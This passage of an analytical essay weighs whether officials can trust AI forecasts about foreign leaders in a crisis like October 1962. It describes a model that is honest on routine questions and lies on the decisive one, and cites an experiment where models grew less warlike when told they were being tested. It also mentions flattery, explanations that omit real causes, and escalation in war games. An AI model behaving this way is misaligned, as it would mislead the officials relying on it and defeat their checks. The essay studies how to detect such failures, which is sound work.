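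How much a 5 per cent suspicion of deception matters depends on what the officials mean to do. With the invented numbers used earlier, Kennedy needed to be 91 per cent sure that Khrushchev would give way before attacking an anti-aircraft site, as Thompson suggested. Starting from 20 per cent, he needed a forecast 40 times as likely when true as when false. Suppose that the honest version of a model never makes a mistake, and that the deceptive version always predicts that Khrushchev will give way. If Khrushchev would actually refuse, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the model will predict he will give way. That prediction is therefore only 20 times as likely when true as when false, which raises Kennedy's confidence from 20 per cent to 83. This is too low to justify the attack, however skilled the model is, but the letter required less certainty.

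A model could deceive selectively only if it could tell the important question from the routine ones. There is some evidence that models notice such differences, as Chupilkin cites work showing that they can recognise when a question looks like a test. In the war experiment, Chupilkin asked every question in two versions, one of which began by telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. In that version, willingness to start a war fell for all 20 models, and the average dropped from about 21 to 7. The probability of success was now the most important fact for only eight models, while civilian casualties mattered most to the other twelve.

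Chupilkin does not call this deception, and the models did not have to detect the test, because the question described it. But officials who examine a virtual leader in an obvious test may get different answers than they would in a crisis, and they may misjudge which facts those answers depend on. A model could easily recognise a real crisis, because the officials would have to describe it to ask for advice.

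Nobody has shown that an AI model distorted a forecast about a foreign leader for purposes of its own, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration. But the same arithmetic applies to an honest model that is reliable about party congresses and unreliable about cornered leaders with nuclear weapons, because it would also build up a good record before it failed. In Payne's games, one model was restrained until a deadline approached, and its opponent did not see the change coming.

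### The case for using them

Human advisers can deceive in the same way. Intelligence services have always had to consider that an agent may supply true reports for years to make them believe a single false one, so even 100 true reports do not prove his loyalty. Honest advisers have motives too, as Thompson did over Turkey and Mubarak over Kuwait.

Supporters of AI models can also point out that nobody knows much about how accurate the human specialists are. Thompson's record comes to about a dozen forecasts, several of which nobody can score. A government could ask a model one question a week about each of 50 leaders and have 2,600 recorded forecasts after a year. Scoring them would show whether the model was overconfident and which leaders it predicted badly. The government could also keep the same version in service, so that the model it consulted in a crisis was the one it had tested.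 The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, so the model's forecasts might be good.

This argument is strong for routine work, where analysts soon discover a wrong answer and can correct for it. A large record would probably expose a model that only imitated speeches, because leaders act differently from what their speeches suggest even in ordinary weeks. It would expose a model that flattered its users only if it included questions as officials actually worded them, including wording that revealed the answer they hoped for. It would do much less to rule out a failure that appears only in a crisis.

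A model's faults are also more dangerous than a person's because the model can be copied. A disloyal ambassador gives bad advice to one group of people, and investigators can look into his past and bank account. A flawed model might advise every department at once, and each would find that the others had heard the same thing.

### Which checks work in a few hours

On 27 October, Kennedy had about ten hours between the second letter's arrival and his reply. AI may leave leaders with less time. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) expects AI to shorten reaction times over the next five years, while *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down.

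A record of past forecasts can help in a short crisis only if somebody started keeping it long before. During the crisis, officials could write down what the model expects in the next few hours, such as whether a particular ship will stop, and check the results, but they would have only a handful. A model that lied only about the main question would still pass. Writing the forecasts down is still worthwhile, because the participants will remember them differently within weeks.

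Officials can put the same question to a second model, from a different developer, in minutes. If each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of lying about the question, the chance that both will lie is 1 in 400. If a shared flaw makes them lie together, the chance is still 1 in 20. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models behave alike in some respects. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a large comparison in which the Chinese model Qwen2 chose to escalate almost 45 per cent of the time, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so about as often. All three are now old. Chupilkin's experiment used newer models from 13 developers, and all of them became less warlike when told about the test, by between 5 and 27 points. Agreement between two models about a leader is therefore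 weak confirmation, but asking both is still useful because a disagreement quickly shows officials that the question is harder than either answer suggested.

Human specialists are a better check if they have sources the model has not seen and form their opinion before they read its answer. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that human sources remain important. Gordievsky's copies of KGB instructions show what a human source can add, but an agent in Moscow usually cannot report within hours. In a short crisis, the government has to rely on specialists who are already available, as Thompson was. It will have them only if it kept training and promoting them while the chatbot seemed to be doing their job. Brennan and colleagues say that they are not trying to replicate human specialists, which is sensible, but a finance ministry may still want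 to replace specialists with a model to save money.

Officials can also require the model to point to its evidence, which they can check quickly if it is short. Anyone in the ExComm could have reread Khrushchev's letter in a few minutes, and in the Arctic game the Latvian attaché spotted the false claim about the treaty during play. But only one of the six Snow Globe players asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. Wolfe recommends also requiring the model to list the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. That would help officials find gaps in an honest model's reasoning, but a model can produce such a list after reaching its answer, and Chupilkin cites research in which models' explanations left out things that had affected their answers. Checking the documents a model cites also won't reveal any that it left out, unless someone has time to search the rest of the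 file.

Direct contact with the adversary provides information that was not in the file. When Dobrynin asked Robert Kennedy about Turkey, the Americans learned that the subject was still open and could respond in the same conversation. Letters took hours to arrive in 1962, but the hotline later cut this to minutes. This check can therefore work in a crisis lasting hours if both sides keep the line open and someone with authority answers. It fails if the other leader lies, as Saddam did about Kuwait, or has not yet made up his mind. Even then, officials can compare his reply with the model's prediction, if they wrote it down before they called.
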